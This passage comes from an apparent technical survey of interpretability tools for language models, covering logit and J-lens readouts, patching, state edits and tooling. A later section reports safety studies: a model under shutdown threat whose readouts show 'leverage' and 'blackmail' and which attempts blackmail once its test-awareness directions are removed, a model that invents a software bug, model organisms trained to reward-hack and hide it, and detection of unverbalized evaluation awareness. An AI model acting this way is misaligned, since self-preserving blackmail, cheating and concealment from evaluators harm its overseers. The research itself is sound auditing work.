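Both uses show that a few value vectors can push the output in a chosen direction. They are weaker evidence of what the model does by itself, because turning on a vector sets it to the layer's highest level regardless of the prompt. Ranking neurons by coefficient is also only a rough guide to their importance. A neuron with a coefficient of 4 and a value vector of length 1 adds less to the state than one with a coefficient of 2 and a vector of length 5.

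### The LM Transparency Tool

A transformer can have thousands of heads and sometimes millions of neurons, so users need to know where to look first. The *LM Transparency Tool*, published by Meta researchers in 2024, starts with a graph of the parts that mattered most for one prediction. Each token position has a column of circles, with two per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. Lines between columns represent attention, and squares represent feed-forward blocks.

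The software draws the graph backwards from the last state of the chosen position. At each step, it estimates how much each incoming part contributed to the state, keeps the parts above a threshold and continues from them. The user can adjust the threshold to make the graph denser or sparser. One run of the model is enough to prepare the graphs for all positions. Meta's team says the method is about 100 times as fast as typical patching searches, which need a new run for each part they test.

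This backward search can find components that direct logit attribution misses. If a feed-forward block retrieves "Rome" at "um", its direct contribution to the prediction at "of" is zero, because it writes only to the residual stream at "um". Direct attribution attributes the prediction only to the heads that carry the information to "of". The graph can continue from those heads back to "um" and to the blocks that shaped the state there.

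Clicking a line shows the attention head most responsible for it and two maps. One map shows the head's attention weights, which always add up to 1 for each position. The other shows contributions, which add up to the head's importance at that step, so this map is nearly empty for a head that matters little. For a feed-forward block, the tool lists the neurons that contributed most, whereas LM-Debugger lists those that activated most strongly.

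The graph measures contributions to a state, so it does not depend on which token the user is interested in. A part can therefore look important without raising the logit for "Rome" relative to those for other tokens. To find out what a part does, the user can open a list of the tokens whose logits it raises most and another of those it lowers most. Both lists are available for whole blocks, single heads and single neurons.

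One published example uses OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. The prompt mentions a war that began in 1732, and the model has to predict the year it ended. The feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32, which puts the end of the war after its beginning. It is plausible that the block compares numbers, since Zhang and colleagues mention that patching experiments had found a greater-than mechanism in GPT-2, but one prompt cannot show this. If the block does compare numbers, it should promote numbers above 58 when the year is changed to 1758.

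The list of lowered tokens is useful in another example, where feed-forward neurons in layer 5 of the same model suppress the input token. A list of promoted tokens alone would not show this.

### VISIT and Transformer Debugger

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) draws a finer graph for GPT-2, with nodes for individual neurons and for the vectors inside the attention block. Each node's label is the top token of its projection, and its colour shows how highly that projection ranks the model's final prediction. The software draws only the strongest connections at each step to keep the graph readable.

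For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention block raises the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. The projections of its two largest heads centre on "Yamato", a historical name connected with Japan, and "cities", and the sum of the two heads' outputs leads to "Tokyo".

Each head first produces a short vector, which the output matrix $W_O$ converts to the width of the residual stream. While building the tool, Katz and Belinkov also found that skipping this conversion is an easy mistake for programmers to make. On 100 factual prompts, they compared the top 50 tokens of each head with those of the whole block. When they projected the heads without $W_O$, the lists had no tokens in common. With $W_O$, the overlap increased with depth, apart from a drop in the final layers.

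OpenAI released its Transformer Debugger in March 2024. A user asks why a small model predicted one token and not another, and the tool lists the components that contributed, with automatically written explanations. The user can also switch components off and see the effect. InfoQ (2024) reported that the release included software for running GPT-2 models and collections of the texts that most strongly activate each neuron and head. Besides neurons and heads, the tool covered the features of sparse autoencoders, which have since displaced neurons in much of this work.

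### Neurons with several roles

Many neurons fire for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. These directions generally don't line up with single neurons. A label based on the top tokens of a neuron's value vector may therefore fit one of the neuron's roles but be wrong for the prompt on screen.

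LM-Debugger's search makes the problem easy to overlook because it returns only the vectors whose tokens match a theme. Turning a vector off can also affect predictions about other subjects. Before trusting a neuron's label, a user can check which texts activate it in Transformer Debugger's collections.

### Why an update is harder to read than a state

Zhang and colleagues warn that vocabulary projection may be less accurate for vectors inside attention and feed-forward blocks than for the residual stream. Training fits the final normalization and $W_U$ to complete residual-stream states, not to the updates that blocks add to them.

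Katz and Belinkov give an example from GPT-2 Small in which the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct continuation is "Mary". Projecting the layer 10 attention update by itself ranks "John" first and gives "Mary" a probability of about 2%. After the model adds the update to the residual stream, projecting the result gives "Mary" almost 93%. A user who saw only the first projection would conclude that the attention block supports the wrong name. Measuring the update's contribution in logits, on the scale of the full state, is safer than applying a softmax to the update alone.

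An update may also affect the prediction only through later layers. Direct attribution then gives it little or no credit, even if the prediction depends on it. It gives too much credit to an update that later layers counteract. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes later heads that, in prompts like the one about Mary, lower the logit of a name retrieved by earlier heads. If an earlier head is disabled, the later ones have less to suppress, so the prediction can change by less than the earlier head's contribution.

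Direct attribution can produce a long list of parts that may be responsible for a prediction. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, found that direct attribution consistently selected more parts than patching did. It also found no principled cutoff for the list, and a different threshold could have changed its length considerably.

### What is in use in 2026

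The code for all four tools is public but shows little sign of upkeep. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, dates the last change to Transformer Debugger to June 4, 2024, about three months after its release. SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool by facebookresearch* rates the Meta tool as inactive, with no changes for a year. The Meta tool's licence also prohibits commercial use, while Transformer Debugger's MIT licence allows it. LM-Debugger and VISIT are older still and will probably need library versions from their time. LM-Debugger and the Meta tool also came with online demos, which a teacher should test before planning a class around them.

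Researchers have largely moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder of this kind is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector *x* from the model, such as a state or an update, out of a long list of feature strengths *s*. Its training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|s\|_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalizes errors, and the second keeps most features at zero. van Duijn and colleagues report that the resulting features tend to have one meaning each far more often than neurons do. Each feature has a fixed direction, so a tool can project it onto the vocabulary just like a value vector. A feature that promotes "Food" and "food", for instance, probably stands for food.

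Attribution graphs now do much of what the LM Transparency Tool and VISIT did. They show which features were active on a prompt and how those features influenced one another and the output. Zhang and colleagues think these graphs are often easier to interpret than graphs of the model's raw components, but treat attribution scores as hypotheses that still need to be tested by intervention. The autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly, so the graph leaves out some of the model's computation.

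These autoencoders require training for every model and usually for every layer. Direct logit attribution needs only the updates from one ordinary run, and new studies still rely on it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, applies it to models trained from scratch on a small copying task, holding the normalization's scale fixed as above.

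## Testing whether the model uses what the lens shows

A lens computes its readout from a state alone, so it cannot show whether later layers use what the readout displays. If "Rome" appears in the readout for "um" at layer 40, the model may never use it there and may get its answer from another position. The model may also rely on information that no lens turns into a recognizable word, so a cell that shows only nonsense may still matter. To test whether the model uses a state, the user has to change that state and run the rest of the model again.

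### Dragging the Eiffel Tower onto the Colosseum

Activation patching replaces a state in one run with a state from another. In PatchLens, the user does this by dragging one cell onto another. The example that Lincroft and colleagues use takes six steps:

1. The user enters a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of".
2. The software runs the model on the source prompt and stores the states. The model predicts "Paris".
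3. The software runs the model on the target prompt. The model predicts "Rome".
4. The user drags the source cell for "Tower" at layer 20 onto a cell of the target grid in the same layer.
5. The software runs the target prompt again, overwrites the state in the chosen place and lets the remaining 60 layers compute as usual.
6. The user compares the new prediction with the one from step 3. It is now "Paris".

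The two landmarks' names have different numbers of tokens, so the prompts don't line up and the user has to decide where to drop the cell. The last token of "Colosseum" is the natural place, because the model has processed the whole name by then.

The patched state was what Lincroft and colleagues call causally sufficient to produce "Paris" in the Colosseum prompt. This is a stronger result than any readout, but it leaves several questions open.

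The patch moves all 8,192 numbers of the state, not just the part that a lens translates as "Paris". The state at "Tower" presumably also identifies the building, so the patch would succeed whether the model retrieves the city there or only at "of".

One successful patch also doesn't show that layer 20 is special. The residual stream carries most of a state on to the next layer, so a patch at layer 19 or 21 would probably work too. The result also doesn't show that the model treats other landmarks the same way. Lincroft and colleagues note that researchers normally repeat the patch across layers, positions and prompt pairs and plot how the output changes. For the Colosseum prompt, a full sweep takes 800 patched runs per prompt pair. These include 80 patches at "The", one per layer, which serve as controls because both prompts have identical states there and the output must stay the same.

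An unsuccessful patch is harder to interpret. The information may be elsewhere, or it may be in two places, so that replacing one copy leaves the other intact.

### Editing a single word

*MicroLens*, a viewer built around the same kind of grid, allows narrower edits. Users can copy a whole state from another prompt or change only the part that corresponds to one word. The developers tested these edits on Gemma-3-4B-it, the chat version of the 34-layer Gemma model from the spider example.

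A push moves a state *h* towards a word *w*:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \hat d_w$$

Here $\hat d_w$ is the word's direction, scaled to length 1, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of the state. With α = 1, the push is therefore as long as the state itself. A swap exchanges one word for another. It starts from the amount *r* of the old word *o* in the state:

$$r = h \cdot \hat d_o$$

The edit takes this amount out and puts in *s* times as much of the new word *n*:

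$$h' = h - r\,\hat d_o + s\,|r|\,\hat d_n$$

In the three-token model from earlier, with state (1, 3) and no gain, pushing the state towards Paris with α = 1 gives (4.16, 3). This raises the probability of Paris from 0.11 to 0.44 but leaves the Rome component unchanged. Swapping Rome for Paris with *s* = 1 instead gives (4, 0) and raises the probability of Paris to 0.77.

A word's direction is its row $u_w$ in the unembedding matrix for the logit lens, and $J_\ell^\top u_w$ for the J-lens. The developers compared the two directions for 203 words using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33, so a word's two directions are quite different in most of the model.

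To find out which direction works for which edit, the developers used prompts with five solved examples followed by an unsolved one. In the country task, for instance, the last item might be "France", and the model answers "Paris". They tried to change the answer to "Tokyo" either by pushing the state at the last token towards "Tokyo", or by swapping "France" for "Japan" at the country's token, with *s* = 2, and leaving the model to produce the capital. For comparison, they made edits of the same size in a random direction. They also copied the whole state from a prompt that contained "Japan", which gives an upper limit on what a swap could achieve.

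| | Country to capital | Product to company | Antonym | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push works from layer: logit lens | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Push works from layer: J-lens | 28 | 30 | 22 | 27 |
| Swap success: J-lens, best layer | 73% | 45% | 0% | 1% |
| Swap success: logit lens | 2% | 16% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Swap success: random direction | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Success when copying the whole state | 99% | 95% | 80% | 88% |

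A push "works" in this table once it makes the chosen word the top prediction for at least 90% of items. For the two factual tasks, the logit-lens swap rates are from layers 20 and 21, where the J-lens swap did best.

The logit lens is better for pushing because the model's last step turns the lens's direction for a word into that word. The residual stream carries the added vector to that step almost unchanged, so the model outputs the word. Later layers tend to turn a J-lens direction into the word, so the J-lens suits a swap at the country's token, where the model still has processing to do.

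A successful J-lens swap is more informative than a successful push. A push equal in length to the state can force a word into the output even if the model doesn't normally compute anything like it. The swap changes the state by only 1% to 5% of its length, and the model must still derive the capital. When the swap fails, the model usually keeps its original answer. In a separate comparison on 20 pairs per task, the swap did 79% as well as copying the whole state for capitals and 62% as well for companies.

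The developers chose the best layer after seeing the results, which tends to inflate success rates. To check for this, they also chose the layer using a random half of the pairs and tested it on the other half. The success rates changed by at most five percentage points.

### When a swap can work

The J-lens swap failed completely on antonyms and almost completely on translations, although copying the whole state succeeded in at least 80% of cases. The state must therefore contain the word in some usable form, but not along the word's J-lens direction. The J-lens ranks a country first or second at its own token from layer 1 onwards, but at layer 4 it ranks the antonym and translation words only about 200th at theirs.

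The developers attribute this to averaging. The J-lens captures the effect a word has in most contexts, and a word with many meanings has no single typical effect until the context makes clear which meaning applies. They found that words with more listed senses did rank lower. In the dictionary they used, "flat" has 24 senses and "decorative" has one.

A swap is only worth trying if the J-lens ranks the old word highly at its own token, which users can check quickly. In an antonym prompt ending in "undue", swapping that word for "rural" with *s* = 4 made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens still showed formatting symbols at that word's token, and from layer 21 the edit came too late to produce "urban".

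Every edit at the word's own token stops affecting the answer after a certain layer, because later positions have already collected the relevant information through attention. The developers call this point the handoff. When they replaced the state at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan, the model answered "Tokyo" for swaps at every layer up to 21 and "Moscow" for swaps from layer 22 on. A swap in a late layer can therefore have no effect even if the model used the word earlier.

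### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*MicroLens* also tested prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", a model can first work out "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gemma correctly answered 25 of 46 of these questions and 30 of 51 similar questions about cities in other countries. In most of its errors, it gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Florida" for Tampa. The developers kept only the correct answers.

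"Texas" appears at two token positions. At "Dallas", the J-lens lists it among the top five tokens from layer 6, while the top token is still "Dallas". At the last token, "Texas" enters the top five at layer 23, three layers before "Austin". The logit lens typically lists the state much later at the city's token, from layer 22.

Swapping the state for another at the city's token made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. With "California" in place of "Texas", it answered "Sacramento". The same edit with logit-lens directions worked in 38% of pairs, and random edits never worked. Replacing the city instead, such as Dallas with Oakland, worked in 65%. Swapping the state at the last token gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. In the Dallas prompt, that swap made the model answer "California".

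The developers conclude that the model computes the capital from "Texas" at the city's token and does not use the "Texas" at the last token. The first claim is well supported. The second is less certain because the J-lens and logit-lens directions grow more alike in late layers. A swap there partly pushes the output directly, which would explain why the model said "California". This edit didn't redirect the answer, but a different edit at the same position might.

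In 77% of the prompts about the other countries, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, as if the model had memorized a direct link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's token still redirected the answer in 98% of pairs. If the direct link is real, the edit made the model use the country when it doesn't normally need to. These swaps used *s* = 4, so they added four times as much of the new country as they removed of the old one. A successful edit shows that the model can use a word, but a strong edit is weaker evidence that it normally does.

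### The same word in four tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran similar tests on Claude models. Their swap exchanges the amounts of the two words. If *V* is the matrix whose two columns are the words' J-lens directions, $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse and σ switches two numbers, then

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

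The pseudoinverse accounts for any overlap between the two directions. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the swap made the matching new answer the top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would replace the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses that word before it has the answer.

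Their clearest example of a readable word without a role in the output is a set of passages in which the language is obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they asked Sonnet 4.5 one of four kinds of question and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the question's tokens:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
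| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four tasks. It influenced the answer only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. A user therefore cannot assume that a result for one question holds for another, even if both contain the same passage and produce similar readouts.

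### Answers that appear before the reasoning

Chat models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer. A lens can test whether the answer is already present when the reasoning starts, because the causal mask prevents the hidden states at the question's tokens from depending on later text. *MicroLens* asked Gemma for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands and told it to think step by step. The J-lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25, before the model had written anything about Australia.

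They repeated the test on 400 questions, kept the 258 that Gemma answered correctly, and counted how often a lens ranked the answer first in at least one cell before the reasoning. With so many cells, a word could rank first by chance, so they also tracked a plausible wrong answer to each question.

| Type of question | Correct answers | Logit lens | J-lens | Wrong answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
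| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two linked facts | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Deduction or tracking changes | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

In the ordering puzzles, the model seems to find the answer only while writing out its steps. For the other types, the lens often shows the answer before the writing starts, but the developers did not edit the model's hidden states in this experiment, so the model might still base its final answer on the written steps. To test this, one could swap the answer in the hidden states at the question for a different one and see whether the reasoning, the final answer, or both change.

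Li and colleagues, who tracked nine models through their written reasoning, tried two kinds of intervention. In one, they replaced the text of steps written after the answer had become stable in the logit lens. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that those steps contributed little. In the other, they weakened the answer token's direction $\hat d$ in the state:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \,(h \cdot \hat d)\, \hat d$$

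At α = 1, this removes the direction completely. Li and colleagues also tried 3, 5 and 10, which push the state past zero and away from the answer, and reported the strength with the largest effect. This makes it more likely that the answer changes for some reason other than losing the information. An equally strong edit in a random direction is the natural comparison.

### How far the methods agree

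Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which decodes a state by inserting it into another prompt. They used both methods to check, at each step of the reasoning, whether the model had already reached the correct answer. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps in the middle layers and 74.7% in the last layer.

Almost all the disagreements were steps where only Patchscopes found the answer, which made up about a quarter of all steps. The logit lens alone found it in 0% of steps in the middle layers and 1.5% in the last. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the logit lens rarely shows an answer too early. However, the extra layers that Patchscopes uses can add conclusions, so the comparison alone can't show which method is right about the steps where they disagree.

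Agreement with the tuned lens was much higher, at least 99.2% in four tests. But the two methods can easily make the same mistake, because they share an unembedding matrix and the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output. Agreement between any two readouts also doesn't show that the model uses a word, since both can show a word that the model ignores.

### Information that a lens does not show

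Research on function vectors addresses the opposite error. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as naming capitals, without solved examples in the prompt. To compute one, researchers average the last token's state over prompts with solved examples and subtract the average over prompts without them. They then steer the model by adding a multiple of the difference to the state in a new prompt.

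Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens couldn't find the correct answer. The study covered 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Steering counted as working if accuracy exceeded 10%. An answer counted as readable if the lens had its first token among the top ten in more than 10% of cases at the best layer. The 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

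| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

The ten cases in the lower left are the surprising ones. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while it appeared in the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time. Nadaf suggests that function vectors contain instructions for a computation rather than answers. Consistent with this, projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary gave mostly unrelated word fragments, even on tasks where steering was more than 90% accurate.

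The size of the gap is probably misleading. The lens readings come from runs without steering, and the 5.6% is from layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output, so the unsteered model was rarely about to name the capital. The scoring also differed. A steered run counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens had to show the answer's first token. Even in steered runs, the lens never exceeded 7.8% on this task. If that maximum includes the last layer, the model must usually have started with some other token, or with a different form of the answer, and the lens correctly didn't show the expected first token.

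Stronger decoders only partly closed the gap. A simplified tuned lens closed one of 14 gaps (counted slightly differently), but it could only rescale each entry of the state and add an offset, so it could not correct a rotation as a full tuned lens can. A small neural network trained to read the answer from the state succeeded in five of the ten cases. Nadaf found no decoder that worked in the other five.

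Such tests need controls. On a task about the colours of objects, the network had the right colour among its top ten in 82% to 88% of cases, but a second network, trained on randomly shuffled answers, scored 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that both networks could succeed by listing them, whatever the state contained.

The copied antonyms in *MicroLens* avoid the scoring problem, and so does a test by Gurnee and colleagues. They had Claude continue a passage with lines of roughly equal width. Claude broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readouts. When they asked for the length outright, numbers appeared at twenty positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not affect the line breaks. A lens can therefore miss a quantity that the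 model is using.

### Reading Claude during safety tests

Safety auditors look for things a model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. In one test by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

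To find out whether those last words mattered, the team removed the directions of 28 related words and word fragments, such as "scenario" and "simulation", from the states. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without the change:

| | Unchanged model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

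Gurnee and colleagues therefore conclude that suspicion of a test was one reason for the good behaviour, but not the only one, since the model still refused in most runs and gave ethical reasons. This experiment gives better evidence than the readouts alone, but removing 28 directions at every position is a broad edit. A comparison with 28 unrelated words would help tie the effect to the suspicion itself.

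In several other cases, the only evidence is the readouts. When Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, it ignored them in its reply. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the results. Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared where it changed its plan, and "fake" appeared at the word "add". These readouts fit what the models went on to do, but they don't show that the words caused it.

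The team also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, its readouts at the start of the reply contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while a normal model's contained almost none. These words appeared once the model had read documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect familiarity with the subject rather than an intention to cheat.

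The other model had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scores answers during training, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readouts even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the J-lens readouts of a comparison model or in the logit lens readouts of the misbehaving one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the J-lens for screening, but warn that a well-practised behaviour might not show up in the readouts, as with the line breaks.

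### Predicting behaviour from the readouts

For an audit, suspicious words should indicate which prompts a model treats as tests, not just appear in a few striking cases. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model to measure this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep the symbol in its answers but not to discuss tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

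The symbol gives a label for each prompt. It appeared in almost all answers to multiple-choice exam questions, but when the instructions said that this was not an evaluation, it appeared in at most 1% of answers on any benchmark. The label is imperfect because the symbol mostly followed signs of an exam format rather than signs that the user had a hidden purpose.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the states just before the model began to reason. For the J-lens, they compared the probabilities of words related to evaluation with those of words related to ordinary use. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with the symbol scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

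| Set of prompts | Best J-lens score | J-lens score labelled "Anthropic" |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench (prompts with added hints of a test) | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

Even the better column somewhat overstates performance, because it shows the best of 22 ways to compute a score. The BBH figure is also hard to interpret, because the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A method can therefore score well by detecting the format.

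Other methods did no better. The best linear probe, a direction trained to separate the two kinds of run, had a median of 0.661. Activation oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about a state, reached 0.632. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is reliable yet, even on their prompts, where the signs of a test were conspicuous. They fitted every method to the original Qwen model and tested only one trained copy, so the values could differ for another model.

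Finding "reward" and "bias" across many prompts, as in the Claude results, can show that something is unusual about a model as a whole. These AUC values measure a harder task, deciding whether a model recognized one particular prompt as a test. At a median AUC of 0.717, the wrong run gets the higher score in more than a quarter of comparisons.

### A checklist for claims based on a lens

Someone who wants to claim that Llama-3.1-70B retrieves "Rome" at the end of "Colosseum" should do at least the following:

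1. Read the same states with a second lens, preferably one built on a different principle. Report both readouts if they disagree, including the layers where one shows nothing.
2. Intervene on the state. Start by copying the whole state from the Eiffel Tower prompt to find the layers where an edit can have any effect. Then swap only "Rome" for "Paris" in those layers, and record the logits of both words as well as the top prediction.
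3. Repeat the edit in several random directions. Match the actual length of the change to the state, since the same setting of α or *s* can produce edits of very different sizes.
4. Test a second set of prompts with other landmarks and other wording. Choose the layer, the strength of the edit and the words to look for on the first set, and leave them unchanged for the second.
5. Report the failures. List how many prompts were tried, which ones were dropped because the model answered them wrongly, which edits had no effect, and which expected words never appeared.

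## How the software captures, projects and serves the data

A user can read one cell with a click, but a proper test may take hundreds of runs with edits at chosen layers and positions. Where the model runs and which of its values the software keeps determine how long the test takes and which models it works on.

### From prompt to readout

Most of these tools load the model through Hugging Face's Transformers library and run it in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. PyTorch lets a programmer attach a function, called a hook, to any part of the model. The hook runs whenever that part runs, and it can copy or overwrite the vectors passing through.

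*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A hook sets the coefficients of three feed-forward neurons to 10 at the last position, and the model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The code ends by removing the hook, which would otherwise keep the three neurons switched on for every later prompt.

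Tools differ in how much they record. *MicroLens* saves each layer's input and output, the updates from both blocks, and every head's attention weights. The *LM Transparency Tool* also needs the neurons' coefficients and the vector that each head brings in from each earlier token. The basic procedure is the same in both cases:

```
load the model and, if there is one, the fitted lens J

capture(tokens, edits):
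    key = (checkpoint, precision, tokens, edits)
    if key is in the cache: return the stored states
    attach a hook to every layer that copies its output
    attach a hook for each edit
    run the model once
    remove all hooks
    store the states under key and return them

read(states, layer, position, lens, k):
    h = states[layer][position]
    if lens is the J-lens: h = J[layer] · h
    logits = W_U · final_norm(h)
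    p = softmax(logits) over the whole vocabulary
    return the k most probable tokens and their p
```

Only `capture` runs the model. When the user opens another cell or switches lenses, the software calls `read` on states it already has. An edit requires a new run, although the states in layers below the edit and at positions before it don't change.

To record text that the model generates, the software can wait until the reply is finished and then run `capture` once on the prompt and reply together. Because of the causal mask, this gives the same states as recording during generation, apart from rounding. The capture pass is much faster than generating the reply because the model processes all positions of a finished text in parallel.

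### Why tools keep states instead of logits

Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, states of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. For a prompt of 49 tokens, the longest in the *MicroLens* timings, the grid has 1,666 states after the embedding. At four bytes per number, the possible contents of memory compare as follows:

| What the software stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 34 × 49 × 2,560 × 4 bytes | 17 MB |
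| All logits | 34 × 49 × 262,000 × 4 bytes | 1.75 GB |
| Ten token numbers and probabilities per cell | 34 × 49 × 10 × 8 bytes | 0.13 MB |
| The J-lens, for any prompt | 34 × 2,560 × 2,560 × 4 bytes | 0.89 GB |

The logits take about 100 times as much space as the states they come from, though only about 16 times as much for Llama-3.1-70B. This ratio is the vocabulary size divided by the width of a state, so it doesn't depend on the prompt. Storing the logits would also gain little, because the software can recompute them from the states.

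Recomputing the logits for one readout from Gemma requires about 670 million multiplications, roughly a sixth of what the model needs to process one token. Projecting the whole grid requires more than five times as many as running the model on the prompt. A tool therefore saves time if it projects only the layers on screen and applies the second lens only when the user asks for it. It can also save memory by working through one layer at a time and discarding the logits once it has the top tokens. For Gemma, this requires about 51 MB at any moment.

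Heatmaps of a token's rank are harder to serve this way. To find the rank of "Rome" in a cell, the software must compare its logit with all the others, so it must project the whole grid again for each newly pinned word. A map of logit differences takes much less computation because each cell needs only two dot products and its scaling factor.

Some recordings are far larger than the states. For the ten-token Colosseum prompt on Llama-3.1-70B, storing the vector that each head brings from each token would take 4.6 GB at two bytes per number, compared with 13 MB for the states, because there are 64 heads in each of 80 layers and 55 pairs of positions. The *LM Transparency Tool* computes the importance of a layer's heads and neurons only when the user clicks on that layer, and it also computes vocabulary projections only on request.

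### Notebook libraries

Researchers who write their own code usually work in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides a ready-made logit lens for notebooks, written for Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. It records four vectors per layer: the attention update, the state between the attention and feed-forward blocks, the feed-forward update and the state after the layer. It can also process prompts in batches. Wang describes the added running time as small but reports no timings.

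TransformerLens is a more general library whose `run_with_cache` command runs a prompt and returns the logits and the recorded activations. Until version 3.0, the library converted each model to its own common format and by default altered the weights as it loaded them. It multiplied the normalization gains into the neighbouring matrices and subtracted certain averages, neither of which changes the model's predictions. The new loader, TransformerBridge, leaves the Hugging Face weights unchanged unless the user opts into the old processing. According to the project's README, TransformerLens now supports more than 9,000 models.

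NDIF's *nnsight* works with any PyTorch model. A user writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block, and the library collects the instructions, then carries them out during the run. The neuron example takes six lines with plain hooks and three with nnsight. The values don't exist until the run is over, so the user can't inspect them halfway through, but the library can check in advance that the vectors have matching sizes.

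Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on a server with H100 processors. These are the results for the two best known, in seconds:

| | TransformerLens | nnsight |
|---|---|---|
| Load GPT-2 XL | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Load Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| Patch 32 prompts, GPT-2 XL | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Patch 32 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Loading took about three times as long with TransformerLens, probably because of the conversion, so version 3.0 may be faster. Once an 8-billion-parameter model was in memory, the choice of library made almost no difference to patching. A tool should therefore load the model once and keep it in memory.

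The program that runs the model matters more for large collections of prompts. *vLLM-Lens* adds recording to vLLM, a program designed to serve many requests quickly. Its developers found it 8.1 times as fast as plain Transformers, 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, and about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. They ran the comparison on the cluster they had optimized their tool for, and they note that a newer version of nnsight, then in development, was about as fast on a single machine. The gain is probably much smaller for someone reading one prompt at a time, since vLLM gets much of its speed from processing many prompts together.

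### A web application on the user's own machine

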